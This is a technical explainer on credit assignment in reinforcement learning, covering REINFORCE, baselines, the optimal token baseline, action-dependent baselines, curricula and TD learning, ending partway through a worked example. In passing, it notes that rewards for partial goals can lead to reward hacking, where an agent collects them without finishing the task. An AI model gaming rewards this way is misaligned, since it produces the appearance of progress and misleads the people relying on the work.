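# Credit assignment over long action sequences in reinforcement learning: learned baselines, local eligibility rules and reward hacking

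## What is credit assignment, and why are long action sequences hard?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions produced a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It also arises in neuroscience, where researchers ask how a brain strengthens the right connections when the reward comes late.

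*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal case. An agent starts with a choice between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 whatever the agent does afterwards, and the other leads to 0. The agent must still choose between two actions at every later step, but those choices don't affect the reward. Suppose there are 99 of these later choices. The agent receives a single number at step 100, and any of its 100 actions might have caused it. Anyone with a map of the environment could see that the first action alone determined the reward, but the agent has only its record of past attempts.

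### Terms and symbols

The situation at step t is the state, sₜ, and what the agent does there is the action, aₜ. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters. After each action the environment returns a reward, rₜ, and a new state. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards, from the start of an episode to its end at step T. The return, Gₜ, is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

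Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r_T

Discounting reduces the credit an action gets for later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 if it arrives 100 steps after the action, and about 0.00004 if it arrives 1,000 steps after. An early choice then gets almost no credit for a late reward, even if it determined the outcome. Training on long tasks therefore needs a γ very close to 1, or no discounting.

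The value of a state, V(s), is the average return when the agent follows its policy from that state. The action value, Q(s,a), is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. Policy-gradient methods use estimates of these quantities to make actions that preceded high returns more probable.

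### Minsky's problem

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, stated the credit assignment problem in the form that researchers still quote. A game of chess or checkers ends in a clear result, but a vast number of internal decisions led up to it, so "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" The simplest answer he considered was to divide the credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each would receive a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this could work where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that systems built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

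Minsky's cautionary example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. Whenever a whole program succeeded, the system reinforced the individual instructions in it. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took roughly 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because the system reinforced instructions one at a time even though a program's success depended on groups of them acting together. He proposed rewarding partial goals and training on gradually harder problems. Both ideas are used today, although rewards for partial goals can lead to reward hacking, since an agent may collect them without finishing the task.

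The equal-shares scheme is also still used. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes it in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO scores a whole trajectory against others from the same prompt and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in it the same credit. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

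### Why value is only one measure of credit

An action's value doesn't measure how much that action changed the outcome. At the fork, suppose the policy picks either action with equal probability and there is no discounting. Then V is 0.5, the good action has Q = 1 and the bad one has Q = 0. But every action available on the good branch also has Q = 1, so the 99 idle choices there have the same value as the decisive one.

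The advantage assigns credit better. The good action at the fork scores +0.5, and each idle action scores 0 because it is no better than the average action from its state. But the advantage depends on the policy. Once the agent has learned to take the good action every time, V at the fork rises to 1 and the advantage of that action falls to 0, even though the outcome still depends entirely on it. This doesn't harm training, since the policy has nothing left to improve at that point, but it makes the advantage a poor measure of what caused the success.

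Pignatelli and colleagues therefore define credit more broadly, as the influence of an action on an outcome. In their formalism, an assignment is any function that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of influence. The credit assignment problem is to learn such a function from experience. Action value and advantage are two such functions. Others account for what happened later in the trajectory, or try to separate the effect of the action from luck. Later events can matter a good deal. For example, picking up a key is worth nothing if the policy never opens the door.

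They do not settle which measure is best, because the choice involves a trade-off. Action values measure a statistical association between actions and returns, so they are comparatively easy to learn but become unreliable when the environment changes. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable under such changes, but causes are hard to infer from observation alone.

### Which action, and which weight

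So far we have discussed temporal credit, which concerns which of the actions taken over time mattered. A learning rule must also determine which adjustable weights to raise or lower inside the network that chose the action, and a large network has billions of them. This second problem is called structural credit, or spatial credit by many neuroscientists.

Machine learning usually handles structural and temporal credit assignment separately. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021), a review of how brain circuits might assign credit, gives backpropagation as a standard answer to the structural problem. It gives temporal-difference learning, which corrects predictions step by step, as one of the most common answers to the temporal one. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute how much each weight affected the output, which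 is possible because every operation in the network is known and differentiable. It cannot continue back through the environment from a reward to the action, because, as Zhang notes, calling an outside service or executing a program breaks the chain of derivatives. Assigning credit to the action therefore requires another method.

Credit assignment is harder for a synapse, the connection between two neurons. A local learning rule can use only the activity on the synapse's two sides and whatever signal the brain broadcasts to it, and it has to solve the spatial and temporal problems together from that information. According to *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023), most models that derive a synaptic rule from an objective address only spatial credit. The models that do address temporal credit often rely on an eligibility trace, a local record of recent joint activity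 that a later reward can act on. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) still finds the widest gap in temporal credit assignment, and describes the main trace-based method for networks of spiking neurons as working at a scale below deep-learning benchmarks.

### Delay, weak influence and many routes

Pignatelli and colleagues group the obstacles to assigning credit over long action sequences by three properties of the task, which they call depth, density and breadth.

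Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. Sometimes the outcome is delayed because it requires further actions, as when an agent must pick up a key, carry it and then open a door. In the fork example, the outcome requires no further actions and just arrives late. In both cases, the number of possible histories grows quickly with depth, and 20 steps with two actions each allow more than a million. Most methods favour recent actions, assuming that what happened shortly before a reward probably caused it. In the fork example, this rule first strengthens the last few choices, which have no effect on the result.

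Low density means that actions seldom influence the outcome at all. Researchers often run this together with delay, but an action can affect the result every single time and do so late. Influence is scarce when the environment is so random that choices hardly steer it, or when only a few states or one particular sequence of actions lead to the goal. The survey adopts a formal measure. A task is ε-information-sparse if

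max over π of E[ D_KL( P(G|s,a) ‖ P(G|s) ) ] ≤ ε

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The formula compares the forecast of the return before and after one learns which action the agent took, averages the difference over the states the agent visits, and takes the most favourable policy. At the fork, the first action turns an even chance into a certainty, which is worth one bit of information. The other 99 actions are worth nothing. The average is a hundredth of a bit per decision, and it halves whenever the trajectory doubles in length.

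Breadth refers to the number of different histories that end in the same outcome. Having many routes to success makes it easier for an agent to succeed but harder to assign credit, because no single decision is essential and each one gets only a little credit. Common algorithms also stop exploring once they have found a few successful routes. An advantage compares an action with its alternatives, so it will be inaccurate if the agent has hardly tried them.

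Poor exploration can look like poor credit assignment in an experiment. An agent needs exploration to find the key and the door for the first time, and credit assignment to learn which actions led to that success. According to the survey, it is a fundamental open question how many successes a method needs in its data before it starts to learn reliably.

### Bias and variance

All of these quantities have to be estimated from a limited number of trajectories, so the estimates can have both bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Variance is how widely the individual estimates scatter around that average. More data reduces variance but does not remove systematic bias.

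When an action has only a weak effect on the outcome, variance makes that effect hard to detect. Suppose an action raises an agent's success rate on a task from 50 to 60 per cent. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 200 trajectories with the action and 200 without it. If the action raises the rate only to 51 per cent, it takes about 20,000 of each, because the number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. Most actions in a long trajectory are likely to have effects closer to the second case, or no effect at all.

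The observed return is an unbiased estimate of an action's value, but it is affected by the randomness of everything that happened afterwards. An agent can instead add up the rewards from only the next few steps and use a learned prediction for the rest. This estimate varies less but includes any errors in the prediction. Much of the difference between methods is in how they trade off variance against prediction error.

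### How long the sequences are in 2026

With language models, the length of a sequence depends on what counts as an action. When a model reasons its way to an answer in one go, each token is an action and the state is the text so far. When a model works as an agent, Zhang takes the action to be a whole turn: one response, often a tool call, to which the environment then replies. Credit becomes a nested problem, first of finding the turn that mattered and then of finding the tokens within it. His survey gives these typical ranges:

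| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| WebArena (using websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Newer training reports support the turn counts better than the token counts. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), trajectories under GRPO averaged 52 turns but only about 32,000 tokens. Failed attempts were about 40 per cent longer than successful ones, so the blame for a failure was spread over more tokens than the credit for a success. *Interlock* (2026) reports a mean of about 84,000 tokens and 28 turns, with one trajectory in twenty above 171,000 tokens, but these trajectories were recorded for supervised training, not reinforcement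 learning.

The limits developers set support the same conclusion. *T1* (2026), on a command-line agent, used a context of 84,000 tokens in its main run. *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents, allowed 128,000 tokens of context and up to 75 turns by the end of training, while *FC-SWE* (2026) and *ToolAnchor* (2026) both set a limit of 100 turns. This evidence suggests that ordinary agent training in late 2026 involves several dozen turns and tens of thousands of tokens, and the upper end seems to be about half a million tokens. The comparison is rough because some token counts include text returned by tools and others don't.

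The much larger numbers in circulation often measure context length, which is how much text a model can take in at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes pre-training on sequences of up to a million tokens. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish long context from a long horizon, meaning the number of decisions a task requires. A model can read a million tokens and make one decision, and a short-context model can make hundreds of decisions if the surrounding software keeps summarising for it. The number of decisions is what matters for credit assignment, and the methods lag behind the tasks on this measure. Zhang finds that researchers have evaluated current credit assignment methods on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns.

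Real agent trajectories also resemble the fork. *AREX* (2026), on agents for long research tasks, found that most steps were routine and easy to imitate, while a small number of harder steps mattered more for success. Zhang calls such moments bifurcation points and says they are often recognisable only in retrospect. It is less certain that they tend to come early. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that a coding agent's uncertainty about what to do is concentrated in its first steps. Training only on the opening part of each trajectory solved 57.8 per cent of validation tasks, 3.5 points more than training on full trajectories, and used about half the tokens. But an uncertain step is not necessarily decisive, and the method also used a separate judge model for denser feedback, so the gain cannot be attributed to the early steps alone.

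## Why do policy-gradient estimates get noisier with length, and how much does a baseline help?

Policy-gradient methods move a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Without a formula for how the environment responds, they cannot calculate this direction exactly, so they estimate it from sampled trajectories. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a class of such estimators called REINFORCE, and the main algorithms that now train language models are variations on it. Each extra action adds noise to these estimates, and when a task requires every step to go right, longer trajectories also make success so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Baselines can remove much of the noise, but they do very little about rare success.

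### Deriving REINFORCE

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, P(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the current policy, and R(τ) for the total reward in it, without discounting. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ)

Changing θ changes how probable each trajectory is, but not the reward it contains, so the gradient is Σ_τ ∇P(τ) R(τ). An agent can't estimate this sum by sampling, because ∇P(τ) is not a probability. The derivative of a logarithm gets around the problem: since ∇log P = ∇P / P, we can replace ∇P with P ∇log P. This gives

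∇J = Σ_τ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

which is an average over trajectories, and the agent can estimate it by running its policy.

The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of three parts:

log P(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The first part describes where the episode starts and the third describes how the environment reacts. Neither contains θ, so both disappear when we take the gradient. That leaves

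∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ zₜ ], where zₜ = ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The vector zₜ is the score of the action at step t. It points in the direction that makes that action more probable, and backpropagation through the policy network computes it. The agent therefore doesn't need a derivative of the environment or the reward. It runs an episode, adds up the scores, multiplies the sum by the total reward and moves its parameters in the resulting direction.

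REINFORCE in this form multiplies the score of every action by the same number, whether or not the action affected the reward. The estimate is still correct on average, because an irrelevant action is no more likely than its alternatives to coincide with a high return, so their contributions cancel. In a finite sample they cancel only approximately, which leaves noise in the estimate.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

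For any state, the average score over the policy's own actions is zero:

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Now take any number b(s) that does not depend on the action. The average of zₜ b(sₜ) over actions is b(sₜ) times zero. We can therefore subtract b(sₜ) from the return without changing the expected gradient:

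∇J = E[ Σₜ zₜ (R(τ) − b(sₜ)) ]

With a baseline near the average return, the update makes actions more probable after better-than-average results and less probable after worse ones. If there is no baseline and rewards are never negative, the update pushes up the probability of every action in every rewarded trajectory, and the agent can improve only if better actions are pushed up more.

The proof fails if b depends on the action. In the extreme case, b equals the return itself and the estimate is always zero. In a milder case that is common in practice, the baseline is the average return of N trajectories, including the one being evaluated. This multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N. With 16 trajectories, the expected update is a sixteenth smaller but has the same direction, which is harmless.

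Researchers usually restrict baselines to information from before the action. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues proved in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a baseline can also use later events without biasing the gradient estimate, provided those events are independent of the action given the state.

The same argument shows that an action's score needs no multiplication by rewards that came before it. By step t, any earlier reward is a fixed number that the action at t cannot alter. It behaves exactly like a baseline, and its product with zₜ averages to zero. So the estimator can use Gₜ, the return from step t onwards, in place of R(τ):

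∇J = E[ Σₜ zₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

Dropping past rewards does not reduce the variance of the gradient estimate when the only reward comes at the end, as in most training of language models on tasks with checkable answers.

### One hundred coin flips

Turning the fork example into coin flips shows how much noise each version leaves. The agent now makes 100 independent choices between heads and tails. Each choice has its own logit parameter, set so that both sides have probability 1/2. At the end the agent receives a reward of 1 if the first flip was heads and 0 otherwise. The score of a flip with respect to its own logit is +1/2 for heads and −1/2 for tails. The true gradient is 1/4 for the first logit and zero for the other 99.

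Without a baseline, the estimate for the first logit is 1/2 after heads and 0 after tails, which has a variance of 1/16. For each of the other 99 logits, the estimate is 0 half the time, when the reward is 0, and otherwise +1/2 or −1/2 at random, which has a variance of 1/8. Subtracting a constant baseline of 1/2 turns the reward into +1/2 or −1/2. The first logit's estimate is then always 1/4, because the two signs always match. The other estimates become +1/4 or −1/4 at random, with a variance of 1/16 each.

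| Baseline | Variance from flip 1 | Variance from flips 2–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 12.38 | 12.4 |
| Constant, 1/2 | 0 | 6.19 | 6.2 |
| Value of the state, if the state records flip 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the state, if the state hides flip 1 | 0 | 6.19 | 6.2 |

A state-dependent baseline does best when the state includes the first flip, because that flip decides the outcome. The value function then predicts the reward perfectly from step 2 onwards, so the difference between return and prediction is zero for all the idle actions. If the state leaves out the flip, the best prediction is still 1/2, and the value function is no better than the constant baseline.

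The constant baseline halves the variance but does not stop it growing with sequence length. The squared length of the true gradient is 1/16, so the variance of a single estimate is 99 times as large. The agent must average about 99 trajectories to reduce the variance to the gradient's squared length, compared with 199 without a baseline. For 1,000 flips, it would need about 999 with the baseline. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) compares the sum of scores to a random walk, which wanders further from its starting point the more steps it takes. A reward at the end then multiplies the whole sum.

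Even a perfect value function can't remove all the noise. Suppose the last flip decides the reward instead of the first. At steps 1 to 99 the outcome is still open, and no baseline that relies on the past can predict it, so each of those 99 flips again contributes 1/16 to the variance, for a total of 6.2. If flip 50 decides the reward, the 49 flips before it contribute about 3.1 and the later ones nothing. A state-dependent baseline therefore removes the noise from actions taken after the outcome is settled, but not the noise that later random events add to the gradient terms of earlier actions.

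Baselines help much more when returns are large compared with their spread. Suppose every heads earns a reward of 1 as soon as it lands, so the average total is 50. Multiplying each score by the full total gives a variance of about 63,100. Subtracting the constant 50 reduces this to 619, which is about a hundredfold reduction, compared with only twofold before. If the agent also drops past rewards and uses half the number of remaining flips as its baseline, the variance halves to 309.

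### The baseline with the least variance

The average return is a natural baseline, but it is not always the best one. For a single action in a given state, the variance of the estimate is

Var = E[ ‖z‖² (G − b)² ] − ‖E[ z G ]‖²

where ‖z‖² is the squared length of the score. Only the first term contains b. Setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[ ‖z‖² G ] / E[ ‖z‖² ]

The optimal baseline is an average of returns in which trajectories with large scores count for more. Weaver and Tao analysed it in 2001. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001) also derived it in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, and showed that any other baseline b adds a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the optimal one, b*. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the penalty for a single state as E[‖z‖²] (b − b*)².

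The difference between b* and the mean return is the covariance of ‖z‖² and G, divided by E[‖z‖²]. The two baselines are therefore equal when the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the return. This was true in the coin example, where every score had length 1/2.

The mean return can be a poor baseline when the policy makes some actions more likely than others. Take a single flip that comes up heads with probability 0.9 and earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The score is 0.1 for heads and −0.9 for tails. The mean return is 0.9, but the variance-minimizing baseline b* is only 0.1, because b* averages returns weighted by squared score, and tails gets 90% of the weight. The variance is zero with b*, 0.0009 with no baseline, and 0.0576 with the mean return, 64 times the variance with no baseline.

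This matters less in a long trajectory, because most actions hardly influence the return. The size of their scores is therefore nearly unrelated to the return, and the mean is close to the optimal baseline for them. If we extend the example to 100 flips, each with a 0.9 chance of heads and only the first affecting the reward, the mean return is a poor baseline for the first flip but a good one for the other 99. Using it reduces the variance from 8.0 to 0.86.

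A larger error comes from using one baseline for a whole trajectory when the chance of success changes along the way. For example, an agent is much more likely to find the right answer after a useful web search than at the start. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a multi-turn search task, estimating each state's value by grouping states with identical observations. The gap between these values and a fixed baseline set at the first step tended to widen as they allowed more turns. By the penalty formula, a fixed baseline then removes less and less of the variance, and it can end up worse than no baseline. Their measurement treats the value function as the optimal baseline, which is only approximately right. They also state a lemma, which the penalty formula does not depend on, that factors the variance into the size of the score and the variance of G − b. This lemma does not hold in general.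 Within one state b is a constant, and subtracting a constant never changes a variance, so the lemma would imply that no baseline reduces variance.

### The Optimal Token Baseline

The formula for b* has been hard to apply to language models because it needs the norm of the score, a vector with one entry per model parameter. Computing this norm for each token would take a separate backward pass. Language-model training usually uses a simpler baseline, the average reward over a group of responses to the same prompt, as in GRPO. This average ignores differences in the score's norm.

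Li and colleagues designed a baseline that takes these differences into account at low cost. For token t, they average the returns of the N responses in the group, weighting each by the squared score lengths it has accumulated so far:

Bₜ = Σᵢ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ Gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, where Wₜ = ‖z₁‖² + … + ‖zₜ‖²

They replace each squared length with a quantity that the model already produces while generating text:

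ŵₜ = 1 − 2π(yₜ) + Σᵥ π(v)²

Here yₜ is the chosen token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the chosen token had a probability near 1, ŵ is close to 0. For an even choice between two tokens it is 0.5, and for a token with a 1 per cent probability chosen over one with 99 per cent it is about 1.96. Responses with more improbable tokens therefore pull the baseline closer to their own return.

The "optimal" baseline is an approximation. The exact solution contains products of scores from different tokens, which would require storing a model-sized vector for every token. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that scores within a response point in similar directions. They then assume that the remaining tokens will add about the same squared length in every response. These assumptions lead to a blend of the weighted average and the plain group mean, from which they keep only the weighted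 average. The first assumption is hard to accept as stated. The average score is zero whatever came before, so the product of two scores from different steps also averages to zero, a fact they use elsewhere in the derivation. Their experiments support the method better, since a version that weights by the current token's score instead of the accumulated scores trained less well.

They trained Qwen base models on competition-style mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and groups of 16. In one setting the model answered in a single response, and in the other it could write and run Python code over up to five turns. The table gives each method's best score, in per cent, on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

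| Method | AIME 2024, single response | AIME 2025, single response | AIME 2024, with code | AIME 2025, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| Best constant baseline, approximated | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| SimpleTIR (discards invalid trajectories) | – | – | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

Much of the advantage came from stability. In the setting with code, every rival except SimpleTIR collapsed within about 100 training steps as the size of the gradient surged, and SimpleTIR collapsed later. The new baseline kept training stable, and with groups of only 4 it matched the results of groups of 32, which cut the tokens needed by 66 per cent in the single-response setting and 68 per cent with code. Training also stayed stable when Li and colleagues raised the limits to 16,000 tokens or ten turns, though agent training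 commonly involves several dozen turns.

These are good results for noise reduction, but the method doesn't identify which action earned the reward. In the coin example, every flip has the same score length, so the weights are equal, the baseline is the group mean, and the variance stays at 6.2. The method helps when some responses are much noisier than others, but it can't detect when a response has already settled its outcome.

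### Baselines that depend on the action

The proof requires a baseline to be independent of the action it is applied to. But an action often has several components, such as the forces at each joint of a robot. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, used this to build more informative baselines. If the policy chooses the components independently once it knows the state, the baseline for one component can depend on the values of all the others. For component i the estimator becomes

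zᵢ (G − bᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ))

where a₋ᵢ means every component except i. The expected gradient stays the same, because bᵢ is a constant as far as component i is concerned.

The coin example shows the potential benefit. Suppose the agent flips all 100 coins at once, as a single action with 100 components. A baseline that depends only on the state leaves a variance of 6.2, because the flips happen together and the state includes none of their results. A baseline for flips 2 to 100 that also depends on the first flip reduces the variance to zero.

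The measured benefits were smaller. Wu and colleagues counted the training iterations an agent needed to learn to match a target vector in a one-step task. When the vector had 12 components, the new baseline made no difference. With 400, it reduced the count from 304 iterations to 268, and with 2,000, from 672 to 596, or about 11 per cent. The baseline also sped up learning on simulated walking robots and on a task where a robot hand opens a door. In a peg-insertion task, giving the hole's position to the baseline, but not to the policy, sped up learning too.

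Other groups went further and let the baseline depend on the entire action. This biases the gradient, so they added a correction term, ∇E[b(s,a)], to cancel the bias. Several papers reported large gains. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether reduced variance could explain these gains. They split the variance of the gradient estimate at a given step into three sources: the states the agent visited, the action it chose, and what happened afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can improve only on the second, and a good state-dependent baseline already removes much of that.

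They measured the three sources on a simple simulated task with a moving point and on two standard simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. When they used the observed return, most of the variance came from randomness in what happened after the action, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped little. When they used an advantage estimate that relies partly on predicted rewards, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the baselines they could train were far from perfect, and those that used the action reduced variance no more than those that used the state alone. Error in the learned baseline added much more variance than leaving out the action did.

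This left the published gains to explain, so Tucker and colleagues examined the released code of three methods:

- **Q-Prop.** The code rescaled the main part of the gradient but not the correction term, which introduced bias. Once they rescaled both, Q-Prop performed about the same as TRPO, the standard method it had been reported to beat.
- **Stein control variates.** The original paper reported variance reductions of up to a million times. The comparison method had a poorly fitted value function, and adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline achieved a similar reduction. The code also fitted the baseline to the same batch of data that it then used for the gradient, which is another source of bias.
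- **LAX.** On the robot-control tasks, one bug gave the method a different advantage estimate from its competitor, and the code measured the variance of an estimator that neither method used. After corrections, the gain over a state-dependent baseline disappeared.

Some of these accidental biases were useful. The biased version of Q-Prop learned faster, and so did the biased Stein method on Humanoid, though the Stein method was unstable on HalfCheetah. These improvements were wrongly attributed to unbiased variance reduction.

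Tucker and colleagues did not test Wu and colleagues' method because its code was not available at the time. Their measurements give some reason to doubt that the method's gains on walking robots came from lower variance, but they don't apply to the target-matching task, which has only one step. Tucker and colleagues also suggest that action-dependent baselines could help where a single action has a large effect, such as when walking along the edge of a cliff.

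Improving the ordinary value function helped more. Many benchmark tasks end after a fixed number of steps, but commonly used value functions did not account for the time left. Tucker and colleagues had the network predict an average future reward per step, multiplied this by the discounted number of steps remaining, and added a second prediction as an offset. This outperformed both TRPO and the action-dependent baseline on three simulated robots.

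### When every step has to succeed

In the coin example, the agent earned a reward half the time, and the difficulty was finding its cause among 100 candidates. In many other long tasks, the agent rarely earns a reward at all. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.9 and any mistake ruins the result, it completes 10 steps 35 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. To succeed half the time over 100 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.3 per cent of the time. Real tasks are often more forgiving, because an agent can notice an error and repair it.

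A baseline doesn't help here, because the average return is 0.00003 and subtracting it changes almost nothing. If every attempt in a batch fails, an estimator that subtracts the batch average gives a gradient of exactly zero. In a batch of 16, this happens more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, worked out how much data such a task requires. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the variance of the estimate, and analyse REINFORCE with a constant baseline and a single reward for getting every step right. When success is rare, they find that

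signal-to-noise ratio ∝ N × s

where N is the number of trajectories in the batch and s is the probability of complete success. The reason is that only the successful trajectories carry much information. The expected gradient is proportional to s, so its square is proportional to s². The variance is proportional to s/N, because a fraction s of the trajectories contributes a term of roughly fixed size and the estimate averages over N of them. Dividing one by the other leaves N × s.

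To keep the ratio constant, the batch must therefore grow as 1/s. At 90 per cent reliability per step, it has to double for every six or seven steps added to the task. For the coins, doubling the length only doubled the required batch. The improvement also shrinks in proportion to s², so even an agent with a noise-free gradient would learn extremely slowly at first.

Motwani and colleagues show that either of two changes makes the required batch size grow only linearly with the number of steps, and both resemble what Minsky proposed in 1961. One is to reward each correct step. The other is a curriculum that starts with short tasks and adds a step only when the agent is reliable at the current length. The agent then nearly always gets the earlier steps right before it reaches the newest one, so successes remain frequent. Their proof uses a simplified model in which each step beyond the first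 needs its own skill, stored in its own parameters, and learning a new step does not damage earlier ones. A real network shares its parameters across steps, so the result is a better guide to how the difficulty scales than to actual batch sizes.

They tested the curriculum by chaining school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, so that the answer to one problem supplied a number in the next. The model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, was rewarded only for the final answer. The table shows its accuracy in per cent. The first row gives the accuracy expected if mistakes were independent, based on the model's accuracy on single problems before training.

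| | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 82.8 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 47.0 | 38.9 |
| Before training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Trained only on chains of 5 | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Trained on a mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Trained with the curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Accuracy fell much faster with chain length than it would have if errors were independent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Part of the drop may come from harder arithmetic, because inserting one answer into the next problem can produce odd quantities.

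With the same amount of computation, training only on the longest chains did not improve accuracy on them, as the signal-to-noise analysis predicts, while the curriculum nearly tripled it. Training on mixed lengths made the model markedly worse on every chain of two or more problems, which the analysis does not explain. In theory, a mixture should work like the curriculum but more slowly, because only some of the batches have a useful length.

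## How does a learned value function carry credit back through time?

The baselines discussed so far reduce noise, but the agent must still wait for the reward before it can judge an action. A learned value function can provide a signal earlier. If an action leads to a state from which the agent usually succeeds, the predicted return rises, and that rise can reinforce the action long before the episode ends.

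### The 1983 pole-balancer

*Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes an early system that worked this way. The system had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. Many pushes could precede a failure, and the signal did not show which one had been the mistake.

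One part of the system, the "associative search element" (now called the policy, or actor), chose the pushes. The other, the "adaptive critic element", learned to predict failure from the current state and turned changes in its prediction into a continuous reward signal. If the pole moved from a safe position to a risky one, the critic predicted failure more strongly and the recent pushes received a penalty immediately, while the pole was still up.

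Both parts also gave each adjustable weight an eligibility trace, a number that rose when the weight took part in a prediction or a choice and then decayed. The critic's signal changed each weight in proportion to its trace. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) later explained that the two parts need different traces. The critic's traces need to record only which inputs were active, but the actor's must record those inputs together with the chosen action, because otherwise a reward would also strengthen actions that the system had not taken.

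An early push could therefore receive credit because the critic predicted the outcome, or because the trace kept the push eligible for credit until the outcome arrived. Modern actor-critic methods still combine the two mechanisms, and a parameter called λ (lambda) sets the balance between them.

### The TD error

The critic's signal is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

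Here V is the learned prediction, and the value after the end of an episode is zero. The TD error is positive when a step turns out better than predicted, and negative when it turns out worse. The critic learns by moving its prediction a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the new estimate:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

The critic uses one of its own predictions as the target for another, which is called bootstrapping. Both predictions may be wrong, but the target includes one real reward that the earlier prediction lacked.

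A prediction can be a better target than the final result. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a board-game position that a player has learned from long experience loses 90 per cent of the time. In one game, the player reaches this position from an unfamiliar one but wins by luck. A method that learns from final results would rate the unfamiliar position as a win, while TD learning would rate it as a probable loss. The TD rating is more accurate because it leaves out the later luck.

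The argument assumes that the current position contains everything relevant to the result. If the bad position always led to a win when the player reached it from the unfamiliar one, TD learning would undervalue the unfamiliar position, and the outcome would be the better guide to its value. The same problem can arise whenever an agent's observations omit something important about its past.

### A five-state chain

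In a simple example, an agent passes through five states in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the fifth. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value of every state is 1. All predictions start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5.

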